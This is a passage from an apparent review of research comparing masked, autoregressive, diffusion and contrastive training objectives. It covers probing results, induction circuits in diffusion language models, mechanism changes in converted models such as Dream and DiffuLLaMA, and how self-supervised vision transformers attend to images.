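Still, scores on some probes differed by objective. The last column of the table shows how well each model detects that a noun or verb has been replaced with another, which requires fairly exact expectations about words. Among the four objectives that attach a label to hidden words, scores fell as the label retained less of the word's identity. The order was the same in both smaller versions of BERT, though with a near tie in one. The model trained to spot shuffled words had an advantage on the swapped-words probe. The evidence suggests that broad properties such as number emerge under many objectives, while finer expectations depend more on what the model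 is trained to predict.

### Larger matched comparisons

Two projects from 2025 compare masked and autoregressive training directly, at a much larger scale. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 12 datasets with six learning rates and five seeds each, over 15,000 runs in all. These are the averages for models with 610 million parameters and a masking rate of 40%:

| Pretraining | Sentence classification | Finding names | Question answering | Retrieval |
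|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 100 billion tokens | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Masked, 100 billion | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| Autoregressive for 24 billion, then masked for 76 billion | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| Autoregressive for 100 billion, then masked for 52 billion | 88.4 | 92.7 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| Masked, 152 billion | 87.5 | 92.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |

Masked training did better on most tasks, but autoregressive models were just as good at finding names of people and places. Most of the gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the autoregressive model scored 0.4 and the masked one 39.9. On the standard test SQuAD, the scores were 69.4 and 77.8. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps, during which the autoregressive model also had to adapt to two-sided attention. After 12,000 steps of masked training, the autoregressive model's ReCoRD score rose to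 46.8. Its initial near-zero score was therefore probably due to the short fine-tuning run rather than a lack of knowledge about language.

Starting with autoregressive training and then switching to masking gave the best results for a fixed training budget. However, the five-point gain in question answering is uncertain. A purely masked model with a 20% masking rate scored 65.0, while an even split between the two objectives scored only 59.5. The five seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so chance differences between pretraining runs could explain some of the variation in scores.

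The Ettin pairs of Weller and colleagues show the same division of strengths after far more training. At 400 million parameters, the masked model scored higher than the autoregressive model on the inference test MNLI (91.3 against 88.2) and the search test MS MARCO (42.2 against 39.9). The autoregressive model averaged higher on a set of tasks usually given to text generators (53.1 against 48.2), and its lead grew to more than eight points at 1 billion parameters.

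That last lead reflects both knowledge and the ability to generate text. To make a masked model generate text, Weller and colleagues placed three blanks at the end, filled in the first, and repeated the process. At 1 billion parameters, the masked model answered 7.6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 29.3% for its left-to-right counterpart. The two were about level (63.2 and 62.7) on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. But the masked model fell ten points behind on HellaSwag, which involves choosing a plausible ending rather than writing one, so awkward generation cannot be the whole explanation.

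Switching objectives helped much less here. After conversion to masked training, the 400-million-parameter autoregressive model scored 41.4 on MS MARCO, close to its masked counterpart, but its MNLI score fell from 88.2 to 87.6. Weller and colleagues attribute the other project's better results to its small data budget, which favours autoregressive training because that objective learns from every token. The learning curves of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. After about 12 billion tokens, autoregressive training scored 78.6 in classification and masked training 72.5, but by 47 billion tokens masked training was ahead.

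Faster early learning explains at most part of the benefit of starting with autoregressive training, at least for training budgets between 28 and 100 billion tokens. If it explained all of the benefit, the benefit should shrink as training gets longer. In retrieval it did shrink, from 5.0 points at 28 billion tokens to 0.3 at 100 billion, but in classification it grew slightly, from 0.6 to 0.9.

Some tests skip fine-tuning and use the probabilities that models give to text. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models, including the Ettin pairs, on rare constructions such as "let alone". "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that tiny rocks are easier to lift. The paper checked whether models gave more weight to a follow-up sentence that agreed with this when the first sentence used "let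 alone" instead of "or". Larger models did better, and the training objective had no significant effect. Even very small models handled the grammar of the constructions, but models learned the meaning later in training. The comparison between objectives is rough because the paper scored masked models on one word and autoregressive models on the whole follow-up.

When Weller and colleagues had the Ettin models choose pronouns in sentences about occupations, both the masked and the autoregressive models favoured male pronouns, but the masked models chose gender-neutral ones much more often. The scoring again differed, as the masked models filled in a blank while the autoregressive models compared complete sentences.

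### A trace of the first objective in the lower layers

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* examines what changes inside a network after a switch in training objective, which better scores alone do not reveal. The experiment continued training masked models on biomedical text. One version used masking throughout. The other trained on 10 billion tokens of next-token prediction, then returned to masking and two-sided attention for 1 billion tokens. For a French model with 150 million parameters, this detour raised the average score on eight tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. In English, the gains were 0.3 to 0.8 points.

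Measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure, the two versions differed 5 to 44 times as much in the lowest eight of 22 layers as two masked models with different seeds. In the middle and upper layers, they differed about as much as the two seeds did. The difference remained stable through billions of tokens of further masked training. Averaged over the network, it was modest, with 56.5% divergence compared with 49.7% between seeds. CKA can also count stretching of a representation as a difference, even though a linear probe would undo it.

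Freezing layers gives firmer evidence that the change in the lower layers matters. When the lowest eight layers were frozen during the detour through next-token prediction, the score was 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from masking alone. When seven middle layers were frozen instead, it stayed at 61.2. But copying the finished lower layers into the purely masked model made that model slightly worse on the one task tested, so the benefit depends on how the layers developed together. The paper credits the denser training signal of next-token prediction, but the detour also changes the attention mask, which could contribute to the benefit.

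### Representations and scores

Of these experiments, only Voita's and the detour compare the internal representations of models with and without left-to-right training. The differences they find are mainly in which layers hold a piece of information and which layers the objective changes. Alajrami and Aletras also probe representations, but only in variants of BERT. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Weller and Scivetti measured performance, and a model can perform worse because fine-tuning failed to bring out something it had encoded. None of this work identifies a linguistic feature that one objective produces and the other cannot. Because the Ettin pairs have shared data and public checkpoints, researchers could use them to repeat Voita's layer-by-layer measurements on models more than ten times as large.

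## Do diffusion language models compute in the same way as autoregressive ones?

Because masked diffusion models can write whole texts, researchers can give a diffusion model and an autoregressive model the same problem and trace how each one solves it. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) is the cleanest comparison of this kind. It compares small Transformers with one, two or three layers, all trained on the same web text with the same recipe, using three random seeds for each design. The diffusion and autoregressive models differ only in their objective and attention mask. Both have only attention layers, without the feed-forward layers that process each position separately in a full-size Transformer, so researchers can follow a computation from one component to the next.

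### Induction with the answer hidden

If a text contains "the early bird" and later "the early", an induction circuit predicts "bird". The circuit needs two attention layers, each with several heads that separately move information between positions. A head compares a query vector, computed at the receiving position, with a key vector computed at each position that could supply information. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position.

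In an autoregressive model, a head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into each token's position, so in a text containing "early bird", the vector at "bird" also records "early". When "early" appears again, a head in the next layer uses that visible word as its query. The query matches the record at "bird", and the head raises the probability of "bird" as the next token.

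A diffusion model has no visible word to start from. The position it has to predict holds a mask token, and every mask token has the same embedding. Suppose that "the early bird catches the worm" appears twice and that "bird" is blank the second time. The trained diffusion models fill the blank in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes "early" into the vector at the blank, and a next-token head writes "catches". The same two heads write the same two words into the vector at the visible "bird".
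2. In the second layer, four or five induction heads compare the blank with other positions. Some match on the left-hand neighbour and some on the right-hand one. They find the visible "bird" and copy it into the blank.

To measure this, Catruna and Radoi used sequences of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so that knowledge of language wouldn't help. The induction score is how much higher the log-probability of the correct token is than in a sequence without repetition. A score of 4.13 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that repetition makes the correct token about 62 times as probable.

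They then disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with its average over texts without repetition. The two-layer models in this part of the study had forward scores of 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Disabling the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and disabling the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. The induction heads put between 25% and 70% of their attention on the correct source, while the next-highest head put about 3% there. The weights also fit the description, since the match between what a first-layer head wrote at the blank and what it wrote at the source added 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score, and no other combination of components added more than 2.4. All six models that Catruna and Radoi analysed this way had the same circuit, though in different heads.

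The two pathways can also work separately. Suppose the blank is again between "early" and "catches", but the rest of the text contains only "early train leaves" and "old cat catches". The left-hand neighbour supports "train" and the right-hand neighbour supports "cat". In conflicts like this, built from random tokens, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. The difference in log-probability was between −0.01 and 0.32, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 when both neighbours supported the same answer. Disabling the previous-token head moved the prediction towards "cat", and disabling the next-token head moved it towards "train".

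Weaker heads attend to tokens two places away. The score was 0.03 nats when no neighbours matched the source, 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side, and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing, so these models use a window of about five tokens.

### One side compared with two

Since a diffusion model can copy from text on either side, Catruna and Radoi varied which neighbours of the blank stayed visible. These are the average scores at two layers:

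| Model and test | Induction score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion, copying from earlier text | 4.13 |
| Diffusion, copying from later text | 4.07 |
| Diffusion, only the four left-hand neighbours visible | 2.23 |
| Diffusion, four neighbours visible on each side | 4.39 |
| Autoregressive | 3.46 |

The diffusion model is worse at induction than the autoregressive model when both have the same information. It does better only when it can use context on both sides, and its score is then close to the sum of its two one-sided scores. The second pathway therefore adds information without strengthening the first.

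Catruna and Radoi do not explain the weaker one-sided score. The diffusion model has to divide the same number of heads between two directions, and it learns only from the masked tokens in each text, and either fact could contribute. The diffusion models still learned induction earlier than the autoregressive ones. The ability appeared abruptly, after about 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. One-layer models of both kinds never learned it.

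Both objectives produce the same two-layer algorithm, in which heads label positions with their neighbours, match the labels and copy a token. The heads that carry it out differ, so a researcher who searched a diffusion model only for previous-token heads would miss half of the circuit. The result comes from very small networks and random tokens, and it covers only diffusion models that use a mask token. Some diffusion models instead corrupt text by swapping in random words, and these may learn something else.

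### A measure of how much text is missing

The diffusion models also learned to compute the share of tokens that are masked, a feature with no obvious counterpart in an autoregressive model. This share varies from text to text during training. Some diffusion models receive it, or the corresponding time step, as an extra input, but Catruna and Radoi's models did not. A linear probe on the vector at a single position could not predict the share before the first attention layer, but explained 82% to 91% of its variance after that layer, at both masked and visible positions.

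Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Catruna and Radoi also tested whether the masked share affects the models' predictions. They kept the words around a blank fixed and masked more tokens far away. The prediction at the blank became less certain, with its entropy rising by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. They then took the activation along the masked-share direction from a heavily masked text and inserted it into a lightly masked one. This reproduced about 40% of the rise in entropy on average, ranging from 13% to 88% across the six models. A change of equal size in a random direction had little effect. The feature works as an implicit clock, because the masked share shows how much of the text the model still has to fill in.

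The induction circuit barely depends on the fraction of tokens masked, as long as the nearest ones stay visible. With the two nearest tokens on each side visible, the induction score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking increased to 90%. When those tokens were masked, the score fell to about 0.5.

### What changes when developers convert a model

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two autoregressive models with 7 billion parameters and the diffusion models that developers made from them. Dream comes from Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA comes from LLaMA-2. They used four tasks:

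- **Name identification.** The model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-Than.** A film came out in 1975, and the model has to supply a later year in which it became popular.
- **Countdown.** The model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 8 make 24 as 6 × (8 − 4).
- **Semantic infilling.** The model restores "fresh vegetables" in "The chef chopped the ____ and added them to the boiling soup."

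Kong and colleagues classify name identification and Greater-Than as causal tasks, because the text before the answer largely determines it. They classify Countdown and infilling as global tasks. They tested this classification by measuring whether a diffusion model became more certain of the answer when it could also use the text that follows.

For each model and task, they estimated how much every connection between components, or edge, contributes to the answer. To do this, they compared the original prompt with a version altered to change the answer. They kept the 1,000 edges with the largest effects and calculated two quantities. Edge overlap is the number of edges on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one list. An overlap of 0.193 between two lists of 1,000 means that they share about 324 edges. The centre of gravity is the average depth of the important components:

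centre of gravity = Σ l · A_l / Σ A_l

Here A_l is the total contribution of layer l. A lower value means that more of the important computation happens early in the network.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Centre before conversion | Centre after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name identification | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name identification | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
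| Greater-Than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The depth results fit the division into causal and global tasks fairly well. Countdown and infilling moved 9 to 12 layers earlier, Greater-Than moved 4 to 6 layers earlier, and name identification moved slightly later. The edge results fit it less well. In Qwen and Dream, the overlap is higher for infilling than for name identification, although infilling is supposed to require more reorganisation. The overlap also depends on the method. When Kong and colleagues altered the name prompts differently, the overlap was 0.390, twice the highest figure for that task in the table.

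The depth figure of 3.8 is also less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on how many steps Dream takes to fill in the missing phrase. The figure comes from runs with three steps. With two or four steps, the centre was about 10.6, only 3 layers earlier than in Qwen and a smaller shift than the one for Greater-Than. Kong and colleagues conclude only that the centre stayed earlier than Qwen's at every setting. They did not vary the number of steps for Countdown, but the two model families agree closely on that task.

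Experiments that disable parts of the network support the claim that the edges and layers matter. On name identification, removing the edges shared by both models reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92%. On Countdown, disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while disabling random or later components left it at 89.4%. These comparisons use only problems that both models in a pair had solved. For Countdown, that was only a fifth of the problems, so the results may not describe how the models handle harder ones.

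Conversion also seems to spread the computation across more components. Kong and colleagues projected the output of individual components onto the vocabulary to see which tokens each one favoured. On Greater-Than, Qwen scored 3.1 on a measure of how sharply its components favour particular tokens, and Dream scored 0.09. LLaMA's components were less specialised than Qwen's before conversion, so the size of this change depends on the starting model.

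Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole, which changed the objective, the training data, the way the model produces its answer and the course of training. Both diffusion models also use bidirectional attention. A control model trained on the same additional data with the next-token objective would show how much of the differences comes from further training alone.

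### Where a diffusion model looks up facts

Factual recall gives a clearer reason for computation to move into early layers. When an autoregressive model reads "Paris is the capital of France", its vector at "Paris" cannot depend on "is the capital of", because those words come later. Earlier research found that such models collect many facts about Paris at that position and select the relevant one near the end of the prompt.

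LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, combines the two steps. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) masked both the subject and the answer of such sentences. They then restored individual activations from a run in which the subject was visible, and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered 24%, restoring the feed-forward activations in the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

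The first layer copies the relation words into the subject's position. When Guo and colleagues let the subject take information only from the relation words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained. The feed-forward layers then look up the fact using a vector that already combines "Paris" with "is the capital of". If "France" is visible and "Paris" is blank, the same process happens at "France".

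This difference affects attempts to edit facts stored in a model. An editing method that covers both directions raised accuracy on reversed questions about an edited fact from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream and from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA. Published editing methods for autoregressive models gain less than three percentage points on the same kind of question.

Guo and colleagues found the same lookup process in Dream as in LLaDA, even though Dream was converted from Qwen, an autoregressive model. They did not trace Qwen with the same method, relying instead on earlier studies of autoregressive models. But a causal mask makes this process impossible when the subject comes before the relation, so conversion must have changed at least this part of the computation. The direct cause is the change in attention mask, which allows new connections that the diffusion objective trains the model to use.

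### Near-identical early layers in LLaDA

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes a token's vector in LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream, using the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers. Qwen and Dream had no such plateau, and their curves followed each other closely. Neighbouring tokens also had similar vectors in LLaDA's early layers, but in Qwen and Dream they differed considerably at every depth.

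If a layer barely changes the vector, a model might work without it. Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping the layers with the highest similarity, but never two adjacent layers. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
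|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA tolerates far more layer skipping than the other models. The way it generates text cannot be the whole reason, because Dream also generates by filling in blanks and fails with far fewer layers skipped. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant than Qwen, but they compare the base version of Dream with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. The instruction-tuned version of Dream does worse than Qwen with four layers skipped and about the same with two or six, so the results do not show a general gain from conversion to diffusion.

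LLaDA can look up facts in its early layers, as Guo and colleagues found, and still lose early layers easily. These layers appear to share work that any one of them can largely take over. Guo and colleagues found that no single feed-forward layer in the early block had an effect above about 3%, although the block as a whole was nearly sufficient. Goel and colleagues found that LLaDA could not do without long runs of neighbouring layers. With eight layers skipped, it kept 94% of its score on the GSM8K mathematics test when the skipped layers were spread out, but only 40% when they could be adjacent. A small change to a vector can also carry important information while barely affecting cosine similarity.

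Dream's similarity to Qwen also has limits. Goel and colleagues call it a lasting imprint of initialisation, which is accurate for how far each layer moves a vector. But Kong and colleagues found that Dream solves Countdown with mostly different edges from Qwen's, in much earlier layers, and Guo and colleagues found the same fact-lookup mechanism in Dream as in LLaDA. A converted model can therefore keep the original model's overall profile while using its layers for different computations.

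### Can one model support a claim about objectives?

Goel and colleagues conclude that the diffusion objective produces the redundancy in LLaDA. They also acknowledge that LLaDA is the only large diffusion model trained from scratch in their comparison, and that they know of no other of similar scale to the autoregressive models. This one model is enough to establish that near-identical early layers are possible, but not that the objective causes them, because LLaDA also differs from Qwen in its training data, depth and training recipe. Without a second training run, it is also unclear how much the plateau varies by chance.

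Dream shares Qwen's architecture and starting weights, and its diffusion training did not produce a plateau. This does not settle the question, because it could mean either that early autoregressive training leaves a lasting imprint or that LLaDA's plateau came from something other than diffusion.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers of several LLaDA variants on three sets of arithmetic problems. It also used centred kernel alignment, which removes any component that all the vectors share. Such a component could raise cosine similarity without making the layers redundant. Nearby layers were again more similar than distant ones, so the smooth change from layer to layer does not depend on one task or one measure. However, all of the models belong to the LLaDA family, so these measurements don't show whether the pattern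 holds for other diffusion language models.

Small matched pairs of models could test the claim more directly. Vicentino has released the checkpoints of the imperfectly matched pair trained on children's stories. Both models have 12 layers, and measuring the similarity between layers would take little computing power. If the diffusion model had no plateau, the case that the objective is responsible would be weaker.

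### Do the two kinds of model share features?

Researchers need to look at features to tell whether two models represent the same properties, because circuits and layer profiles do not show this. In DLM-Scope, Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Dream, LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3, at six depths in each model, with about 16,000 candidate features per autoencoder. For the diffusion models, they trained separate autoencoders on masked and visible positions.

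Many of Dream's features resemble those found in autoregressive models. One responds to mentions of the Internet of Things, and another to the letters "ht", as in "DHT" or "Mehta". To check such descriptions, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to predict from the description alone which texts would activate the feature. The model was right for 93% of the texts for the Internet of Things feature and all of them for the "ht" feature. It was right for only 29% for a feature described as responding to the letter "e", so some descriptions are poor.

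Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This normally raises the model's loss, because the reconstruction leaves something out. In early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, it unexpectedly lowered the loss when few features were active. Wang and colleagues found little or no such effect in the autoregressive models, and they do not establish its cause. LLaDA's redundant early layers are an unlikely explanation, because Dream shows the effect without having the plateau. The reconstruction may remove variation that interferes with filling in blanks, but confirming this would require finding out what the discarded part contains.

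Wang and colleagues also used features to steer the models. They added a feature's direction to the activations and scored the resulting text for how much more it expressed the feature's concept, adjusting for changes in fluency. With the autoencoders trained on masked positions, Dream scored higher than Qwen at five of six layers. The gap was largest at layer 27, where Dream scored 0.29 and Qwen −0.02. Qwen scored higher only at layer 14, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11.

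These scores do not show that Dream has clearer features. Dream received the added direction at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, while Qwen received it during a single left-to-right pass. Repeated intervention could make steering more effective even if the features were identical. A fairer test would vary how many of Dream's denoising steps add the direction while keeping the total number of steps fixed.

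Denoising does make features in a diffusion model change over time differently from those in an autoregressive model. In an autoregressive model, the vector at an earlier word stays the same as the model adds later words. In the diffusion model Dream, features in deep layers continued to change after the model had filled in a token. They changed more under two orders that filled in the tokens Dream was most confident about first than under a random order. Dream also solved 56% and 59% of the GSM8K problems with the confidence-based orders, compared with 8% with the random order. A tool that reads a feature only once, when a word appears, could therefore miss later changes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes further cases of a diffusion model reasoning in an order other than left to right.

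DLM-Scope uses a separate feature dictionary for each model and compares diffusion models with their autoregressive counterparts on loss, reconstruction and steering, but it does not match their features one to one. Its only transfer test is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream. Autoencoders trained on one version worked almost equally well on the other, except at the deepest of the six layers. This shows that instruction tuning preserved most of the features, but not how many of them Dream inherited from Qwen.

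Researchers could match features between Dream and Qwen directly, since the two models share a tokenizer and can both process complete sentences. One way is to correlate feature activity across many tokens, as others have done for Pythia and Mamba. Another is to train a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that the standard version favours shared features over those that only one model has. A standard crosscoder could therefore make Dream and Qwen look more alike than they are, so researchers would need to check for this bias.

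### Separating the objective from the attention mask

The comparisons so far all change the attention mask along with the objective, but the any-order GPT of Xue and colleagues learns the masked diffusion objective with a causal mask. The model receives the tokens of a text in a shuffled order, each with its original position, along with the position of the token it should predict next. The causal mask blocks only tokens that come later in the shuffled order. If that order is "worm", "catches", "early", "bird", the model can use "catches" to predict "bird", even though "catches" comes after "bird" in the sentence.

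The objective rewards using words on both sides of a gap, so an any-order GPT could plausibly develop some version of Catruna and Radoi's next-token pathway.

But the causal mask would probably make the circuit less reliable. The induction heads can identify the visible "bird" as the right source only if its vector contains information about "early" and "catches". With a causal mask, both words can reach that vector in the first layer only if they come before "bird" in the shuffled order, which happens one time in three. This may partly explain why the causal version predicted text less well than the two-sided one, and why averaging over shuffled contexts closed the gap.

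An any-order GPT receives no mask tokens, so an implicit clock could not count them and would have to track the number of tokens already read. The feature that Catruna and Radoi found therefore depends partly on how the input marks missing text, not just on the mathematical objective, which is the same in both designs.

Training can also combine left-to-right and random orders. Xue and colleagues found that using the left-to-right order for 10% of the training examples greatly improved left-to-right prediction. It also improved prediction in random orders, which suggests that what a model learns from the natural order of a text helps it predict in other orders. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with different shares of left-to-right examples and look for the share at which next-token heads appear.

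## What do contrastive, masked and denoising objectives teach vision models?

The attention mask complicates comparisons between objectives much less in vision than in language. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each one into a vector, and processes the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Patches have no natural reading order, so the network normally uses two-sided attention under every objective. Researchers have trained this architecture to match different views of the same picture, fill in missing patches, predict representations and remove noise, often on the same ImageNet photographs.

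Published vision models also differ in size and training data, so comparing downloaded models can mislead here too unless they match on both. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) lists the original settings of several methods. DINOv2, which combines matching views with filling in patches, used 142 million images and a network with 1.1 billion parameters. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which restores the pixels of hidden patches, used 1.28 million images and 304 million parameters.

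### Global and local attention

Later work builds on *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which compared two vision transformers of the same size, both trained on ImageNet without labels. One was trained with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM, which hides patches of an image and trains the model to restore their pixels.

They first measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. MoCo's attention reached much further than SimMIM's, especially in later layers. They then measured how much a patch's attention depends on where the patch is:

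NMI = I(q; k) / √(H(q) · H(k))

Here q is the position of the attending patch, k is the position it attends to, I is their mutual information and H is entropy. In a picture with four patches, the score is 0 if all four attend to the same two, because knowing k then reveals nothing about q. The score is 1 if each patch attends only to itself. It is 0.5 if the top two attend equally to each other and themselves, and the bottom two do the same.

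In the later layers, MoCo scored far lower than SimMIM. In MoCo, two patches in different parts of a picture had almost the same attention map, which traced the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues call this a collapse into homogeneity. They also found that MAE and BEiT, another masked method, resembled SimMIM, while DINO resembled MoCo even though it uses no competing images. In DINO, a "student" network learns to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher" for another view of the same picture.

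When all patches attend to the same places, an attention layer adds nearly the same vector to each one. This moves the whole image in representation space without spreading its patches apart. Consistent with this, MoCo's layers separated different images and left the patches within each image about as close as before, or closer. SimMIM's layers mostly spread the patches within an image apart and did little to separate different images.

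The difference affects which tasks suit each network. Park and colleagues found that MoCo classified objects more accurately with a linear probe, while SimMIM did better at object detection and, in large networks, at classification after fine-tuning. When they restricted attention to nearby patches, linear-probe accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose. This suggests that the range of attention contributes to the difference in performance.

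### Outlines, fine detail and depth in the network

Spatial frequency describes how quickly something changes across a picture. Broad shapes have low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine textures have high ones. Park and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the grid of patch representations and found that high frequencies were much weaker in MoCo than in SimMIM. Adding high-frequency noise to the pictures also reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's.

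They then tested both networks on pictures with altered textures. MoCo relied more on shape than a network trained with labels did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

Linear probes at each layer showed where the networks hold information about object category. Probe accuracy was higher for SimMIM in early layers and for MoCo in later ones. It kept rising through MoCo's last layer but fell near the end of SimMIM. Park and colleagues think that SimMIM's last layers work as a decoder, turning the network's representation of the image back into pixels. MAE has a separate decoder for this, which developers discard after training.

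The two objectives can also be combined. A network trained with a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss and 0.8 on the masked prediction loss had attention that varied by patch in the early layers and became uniform in the later ones. Networks trained on such mixtures could beat those trained on either objective alone in both linear probing and fine-tuning.

### Why contrastive training favours one dominant region

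Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* that a similar contrast arises in a simplified vision transformer with one layer and one attention head. They assumed that every picture is made up of areas whose patches all share one visual feature. One "global" area contains many more patches than each "local" area. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog might be the global area and a flower a local one.

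Suppose a masked network has to restore a hidden flower patch in an image of a flower and a dog. Its output is an average of the visible patches' features, weighted by attention, and the flower and dog features are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If 40% of the attention goes to other flower patches and 60% to dog patches, the squared error is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If all the attention goes to flower patches, the error is 0. Each hidden patch has its own error, so the network has to learn a different attention pattern for each area.

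The contrastive version averages all patches into one vector per picture before comparing pictures. If sᵢ is the share of attention on area i in one view and sᵢ′ the share in the other, the similarity of the two views is, apart from differences in brightness,

similarity = Σᵢ sᵢ · sᵢ′

If 70% of the attention is on the dog and 30% on the flower in both views, the similarity is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If all of it is on the dog, or all of it on the flower, the similarity is 1. Training favours the dog because attention starts out spread evenly over the patches and the dog has more of them, so it receives more attention at the start and larger updates afterwards. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly all the attention ends up on the global area, whichever patch is attending.

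The imbalance can be mild. If a picture has P patches, the global area has about P^κc of them and a local area about P^κs. The theorems depend on the information gap:

Δ = (1 − κs) − 2(1 − κc)

With 196 patches, κc = 0.9 and κs = 0.3 give a global area of roughly 116 patches and local areas of roughly 5, and Δ is 0.5. With κc = 0.6 and κs = 0.4, the sizes are about 24 and 8, and Δ is −0.2. In both cases, contrastive training collapses and masked training learns every area. When Δ is positive, masked training learns a local area in two stages, as its patches first learn to stop attending to the global area and then learn to attend to their own.

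The proof concerns large numbers of patches, and its two networks differ in more than the type of loss. The masked network's loss is applied to every patch, while the contrastive network's is applied to a single average. The collapse may therefore come from applying the loss to whole images, whether or not they are compared with other images. DINO's behaviour fits this explanation. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reviews theories that treat masked prediction as a kind of contrastive learning, with two different maskings of the same image as the views. On that account too, whether the loss applies to images or patches is a more useful distinction than whether it is contrastive or masked.

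### What later work confirmed and revised

The claim about shape and texture has weakened most. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the standard test, which puts the texture of one object on the shape of another. The texture often carries pieces of shape and colour, and covers the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shape by shuffling small patches.

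Burgert and colleagues did not test MoCo or SimMIM. But local edges and textures both have high spatial frequencies, so SimMIM's apparent preference for texture could partly be a reliance on local shape. Park's noise experiment cannot distinguish texture from local shape.

Contrastive networks may also rely on shape less than the original comparison suggests. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested several on pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Most followed texture more often than shape, although training designed to teach object shape made a network rely on it more. Any preference for shape may come from the augmentations. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that matching blurred and sharp views makes texture unreliable and shape useful, much as colour jitter makes colour unreliable.

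Work on DINO has qualified the idea of collapse by showing that the model's patches remain different enough to show where an object is. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), outlines taken from DINO's last attention layer overlapped the true objects by 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a vision transformer trained with labels on the same data. Both figures come from an extra token that summarises the whole image. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) ignored that token and compared the patches' queries, keys and values with one another. They found heads that separate objects from background in several layers, particularly layers 8 to 10 of 12, while 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer did not help. Choosing heads this way raised an existing method's success rate at locating objects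 by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

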